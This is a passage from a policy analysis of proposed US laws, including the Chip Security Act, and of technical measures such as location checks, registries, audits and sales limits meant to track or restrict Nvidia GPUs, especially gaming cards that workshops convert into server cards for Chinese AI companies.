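The instruction probably had mixed effects on the workshops. Large companies that could no longer buy a legal Nvidia card had more reason to consider converted ones, but companies that obey their regulator on one American chip may be wary of buying others. They could also turn to Chinese chips, which was presumably what the regulator wanted. Smaller AI labs, which seem to be the workshops' usual customers, had less to fear because the instruction reportedly went to big technology companies.

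It also doesn't seem to have deterred the large companies from Nvidia's workstation cards for long. Thirteen months later, ByteDance and Alibaba were among the companies ordering RTX PRO 5500s by the million. The regulator may have changed its mind, or the companies may have ordered in the hope that it would.

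## Proposals to trace or restrict chips that can be reworked

Export licences control who may ship a GPU, but once it is abroad, US officials rely mostly on paperwork to track it. The proposal closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced AI chips to come with a way to detect diversion. The first version would have covered an RTX 5090, but the June 2026 wording excludes gaming cards. Neither version would do much about a GPU that a workshop has already moved to a new board.

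### Two versions of the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a much longer text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defense bill.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Everything in 3A090, 4A090 and related categories | Similar categories, but only products designed or marketed for data centers |
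| Requirement | Location verification before export | Any mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the product |
| Deadline | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| Record of chips | Commerce may keep one, using information from licence holders | Commerce may keep one, using information from designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors too |
| Smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to change how they function | No instruction to require kill switches or limits on where a chip works |

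The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version between these two in March 2026. Its main requirement applied "to the maximum extent practicable" (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June amendment requires no more than Commerce itself recommends to Congress, so inspections would be enough if Commerce recommended nothing stricter. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and several other conditions were met.

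Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law in some form.

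Faisal writes that the Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring. That choice fits the June amendment better than the 2025 bill, which required location checks. But the leaders had not yet released the final text, so it remains unknown whether the exclusion of gaming cards survived the negotiations.

### What the exclusions mean for an RTX 5090

The RTX 5090 is fast enough to fall under 4A090, so the Senate bill would have covered it. Anyone shipping one to a shop in Germany would first have had to make sure it had a location check. The bill didn't require the check on cards sold in the United States, where some smugglers buy theirs. Nvidia might have put it on every card anyway to avoid maintaining two versions.

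The House amendment's definitions exclude gaming cards by leaving out chips not designed or marketed for data centers. They also direct Commerce to keep adjusting the list of covered products so that it includes only data-center products. A separate provision states that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require security mechanisms on products "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". On its own, that provision would leave Commerce free to cover gaming cards, because it limits only what Congress orders.

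Suppose a trader buys an RTX 5090 in Denver and smuggles it to Shenzhen. A workshop puts the GPU on a blower board, and a dealer sells the result to an AI company as a server card. The amendment does not require a security mechanism on the card when Nvidia sells it, because it is a gaming product, or while it is in Denver, because the amendment excludes products inside the United States. Smuggling the card to China breaks existing export rules, but the amendment adds nothing to them.

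The amendment might first apply when the dealer sells the card, because the dealer is marketing it for data centers and the amendment covers transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. Like the existing exemption for gaming chips, the text doesn't specify whose marketing counts. But even on the strictest reading, the duty to secure the card would fall on someone who already deals in smuggled goods.

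The amendment also doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A check without new hardware has to use the driver, the board's firmware or security functions already in the chip. In a conversion, the workshop changes the firmware and the buyer chooses the driver, so only a function inside the die is sure to move with the GPU. If a future gaming chip lacked such a function, the amendment wouldn't direct Commerce to require one.

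Even the Senate bill would not cover the RTX 4090D and 5090D, because it follows the export categories and 3A090 exempts both cards. Any law limited to those categories would therefore miss some of the cards that workshops are known to convert.

### What each proposal asks for

The Act would let Commerce choose among several kinds of checks. The table also lists limits on gaming-card sales, which the Act doesn't include, and a licensing idea from one of the Act's supporters.

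| Proposal | From the chip | From the owner | From the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | An identity that software can read | Reports of resale and scrapping | A record of which chip went to which buyer |
| Timed location check | A secret key, and firmware that answers quickly | An internet connection and a willingness to answer | The location where the chip should be |
| Audit | Nothing, although a readable identity helps | Access to the building | A list of what should be there |
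| Verified disposal | Nothing, if a witness sees the package destroyed | Giving up the scrap or resale value | A list of what it delivered |
| Limits on gaming-card sales | Nothing | Proof of identity, or a reason for a bulk order | Checks on buyers and reports of large orders |
| Licence to operate | A die that won't work without permission | Registration and renewal | Registration at the first sale |

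Most of these proposals depend on the owner's cooperation. The exceptions are sales limits, which apply before a smuggler has the card, and operating licences, which could in principle stop a chip from working even if its holder doesn't cooperate.

### Location checks by timed signals

This kind of location check relies on no signal travelling faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most 100 × *t* kilometres away.

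If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Adding a delay can only make the chip look farther away. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network in Malaysia could also cause one.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centers, and a location doesn't show who is using the chip. Neither problem matters much for smuggled gaming cards, which usually travel thousands of kilometres. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could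 make a chip appear to be in a permitted location, so how far a fast reply can be trusted depends on how well the chip protects its key.

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that uses server data and signal delays to assess whether GPUs are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, as part of an expansion of its export-control programmes, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. It is free and monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

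Nvidia has some power over these companies because they want to buy more GPUs. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would promise to use the tool if that helped customers get approval. Nvidia lacks this power over a company in Shenzhen that buys converted cards from a workshop, because that company has no contract with Nvidia.

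The tool may not work on those cards. According to an Nvidia statement relayed by Voltgrid News, the tool's signed reports are available only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090 may not support them either, and its new owner could leave the tool uninstalled.

### Registries and audits

Both versions of the Act would allow Commerce to keep a record of each covered product, its location and its current user. Neither version specifies whether the record should identify the board or the die, and Commerce could identify a GPU after a conversion only if the record identified the die. Commerce could settle the question in its regulations without another vote in Congress.

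The Senate bill would require only people with a licence or other export authorisation to give Commerce the information needed for tracing. The U.S. House amendment would also let Commerce ask designers and manufacturers, who are the only people able to record which die went onto which board. However, the amendment's product list leaves out gaming cards, which makes this broader power less useful for tracing conversions.

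Audits would have a similar weakness if inspectors only counted boards and didn't switch any on. Rehman also points out that an owner who knows when the Act's "periodic" audits will happen can move hardware before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the argument doesn't need much, and Commerce could require unannounced visits without changing the Act's wording.

The audits would also take place at the "approved destination", where the owner is supposed to have the chips. Auditors could find that chips are missing from a warehouse in Malaysia, but not where they went. They would not inspect a workshop in Shenzhen, because it would never be an approved destination.

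Commerce could audit distributors of gaming cards, though it could not realistically inspect homes. An auditor could use the distributors' invoices and serial-number records like MSI's to look for where several hundred cards left ordinary sales channels. This would work only if the cards were found before a workshop stripped them.

### Verified disposal of retired chips

A repair shop may be able to revive a dead GPU that a data center has written off. One optional mechanism in the U.S. House amendment touches on this. It would let an American company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, periodically confirm that all its covered products are accounted for. The American company would have to give Commerce a verifiable certification that it securely controls the products' operation, repair and disposal, with repairs done under its direct supervision.

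This part of the Act comes closest to dealing with harvested chips because it covers hardware after its working life ends. An American cloud company that used this option for a data center in Singapore, for instance, couldn't sell its broken modules to a local scrap dealer without checking what happened to them. But the amendment doesn't define secure disposal, and a company that used location checks instead might not have to verify disposal.

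A witness to the destruction of retired modules needs to see the GPU packages destroyed, because someone could have removed them before the boards were crushed. Destroying a package also destroys any HBM inside it. Reading the die's identity beforehand would be ideal, but this isn't possible if the module won't start. For dead modules, the best available check may be to match the number of destroyed packages to the number of retired modules, though someone could still substitute a worthless package for a repairable one.

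Compulsory destruction would cost owners whatever they could have earned from the parts. A module with a burnt-out transistor might fetch a good price from a repair shop, and destroying it would also waste usable computing power. An alternative is to let owners sell to approved repairers who report what they do with each chip. This could work in Singapore or Germany, but it would have no effect on repair shops in China, which work on hardware that is already outside the system.

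The amendment also doesn't apply to products inside the United States. An American data center could sell retired H100s to a domestic recycler without verifying their disposal under this section. The recycler would still need permission to export them to China, but verified disposal is meant to stop exporters who ignore that rule.

### Limits on gaming-card sales

Restrictions on retail sales don't require changes to the chip, so they could apply to cards already in production. Sellers could cap the number of RTX 5090s per customer, check the identity of bulk buyers or report large orders. Governments could also end the export exemption for the China-only models. This is the only one of these steps aimed at GPUs that enter China legally.

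A cap of two cards per customer would force a workshop that takes apart 4,000 cards a month to find 2,000 buyers in that time. It could do this, since middlemen already pool cards from many sources, but every extra buyer costs money and might reveal the operation. The cap would hinder wholesale diversion more, because that relies on one reseller obtaining hundreds of cards at once. It would also burden small computer builders, universities and animation studios, which have ordinary reasons to buy a dozen cards.

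A requirement to report large orders seems a better first step than a cap, because it wouldn't restrict lawful buyers. It would have to include distributors in other countries, since MSI's trace led mainly to retail markets abroad, and American officials would need those countries' help. It wouldn't cover used cards, because someone selling one RTX 4090 online can't reasonably be expected to investigate the buyer.

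The AI Overwatch Act, another bill headed for the defense package, would block sales of Blackwell-calibre AI chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. Its effect on the RTX 5090D will depend on how the final bill defines such chips. It would change little for the ordinary RTX 5090, which Nvidia doesn't officially sell in China.

### Building the check into the die

Workshops keep the die during a conversion, so it is the natural place for a check meant to survive the process. The two main approaches are to have the die sign its responses with a protected key stored on it, as the H100 does, or to prevent it from running at full speed unless it detects an approved board, approved firmware or a valid permission.

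A signature makes a harvested GPU recognisable without interfering with its work, but the owner can choose not to request one. A lock built into the die that stops it from working doesn't require the owner's cooperation, but it adds a new way for honest customers' computers to fail. A GPU tied to its original board would also not work if a repairer moved it from a cracked board to a good one.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs and a check of the licence before a chip could connect. Whether it would apply to converted cards depends on details he hasn't published, including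 whether "advanced" covers gaming GPUs and what happens to a chip that stays offline.

The June amendment, by contrast, does not instruct Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality. Its examples of such mechanisms are kill switches and geofencing, which restricts a chip to certain places. Leaving out such a requirement protects customers from a faulty or hostile shutdown, but it also means the Act relies on detecting diverted chips, not disabling them.

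Updating firmware costs less than changing silicon, but it offers weaker protection against a workshop that already has the card. The RTX 4090 checks its firmware at start-up, yet cards converted to 48 GB of memory still run. Better-protected dies would probably make conversion harder, but nobody can promise that a chip will resist skilled attackers for the several years it remains valuable. Neither approach can add a missing hardware feature to the GPUs people already own.

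### Positions on tracking

When lawmakers introduced the Act in May 2025, they said the technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives were much more confident in private technical discussions, where their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

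Newsroom America notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Foster also has an interest in presenting his bill as practical. But his account is believable because Nvidia has since decided to require some of its customers to use a location tool. The trade group's objection is weaker for recent data-center GPUs than it was in March, but it may still hold for other companies' chips and for older products without a signing key. Foster's account doesn't show that Nvidia could track gaming cards.

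Senator Elizabeth Warren supports all three chip bills. Faisal quotes her as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but the June amendment is much narrower. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China.

The Chinese government called the measures a threat to global supply chains in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to put them into the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

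The June amendment distinguishes location checks from remote shutdowns. But the concern has some basis, because a customer abroad can't easily confirm that firmware which reports a chip's location does nothing else. If Chinese buyers distrust tracked chips, they may pay more for untracked ones, including converted gaming cards.

### Whether to cover gaming cards

One argument for the 2025 bill was that workshops convert the RTX 5090, which is already above the export limit. If one workshop converted RTX 5090s for a year at its December 2023 pace, its output would match about 10,000 H100s in peak 8-bit training speed (48,000 × 419 ÷ 1,979). Tracking only data-center GPUs might also push smugglers towards gaming cards, which are partial substitutes and would not be checked.

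Timing weakens this argument. If the Act became law in December 2026 with a one-year deadline, the requirement might not apply until December 2027, when the RTX 5090 would be almost three years old and the RTX 4090 more than five. Most cards of both models would already have been sold. Nvidia could offer a firmware update with a location check, but a workshop would have no reason to install it. In practice, a requirement for gaming cards would apply mainly to the next generation.

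False alarms are a more lasting problem. Suppose a million gaming cards reported their locations and 5 percent went silent in a year for ordinary reasons. If workshops converted another 4,000, investigators would have about 54,000 silent cards to consider, and about 7 percent of those would be conversions. A data center's GPUs run all day at a known address, so silence from a hundred of them at once is a much better clue.

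Regular reports would also reveal roughly where people live and when they use their computers. Nvidia could reduce this risk by storing only the country, which is enough to notice a card in China. But a compulsory reporting function on millions of home machines would still be a target for hackers, and an innocent gamer could be accused or inconvenienced by mistake. No one has published an estimate of what this would cost per card.

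Leaving gaming cards out of location checks seems reasonable for now, even though there is good evidence that workshops convert them. The checks would burden many lawful owners and do little against the workshops' customers, who can stay offline. Nvidia's planned sales of RTX PRO 5500s in China strengthen the case for excluding gaming cards, because they would give AI companies there a large legal alternative to converted cards.

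The case for leaving gaming cards out of all records is weaker. Nvidia and the card makers could record which die went onto which board and which distributor received it, without collecting anything from the final buyer. If police or customs officers later seized a converted RTX 5090, they could read the die's identity and learn where the GPU first left the official supply chain. This would work only for cards that someone finds, and only if the identity survives conversion as expected. The June amendment wouldn't require such records for gaming cards, but the companies could start keeping them without waiting for Congress.
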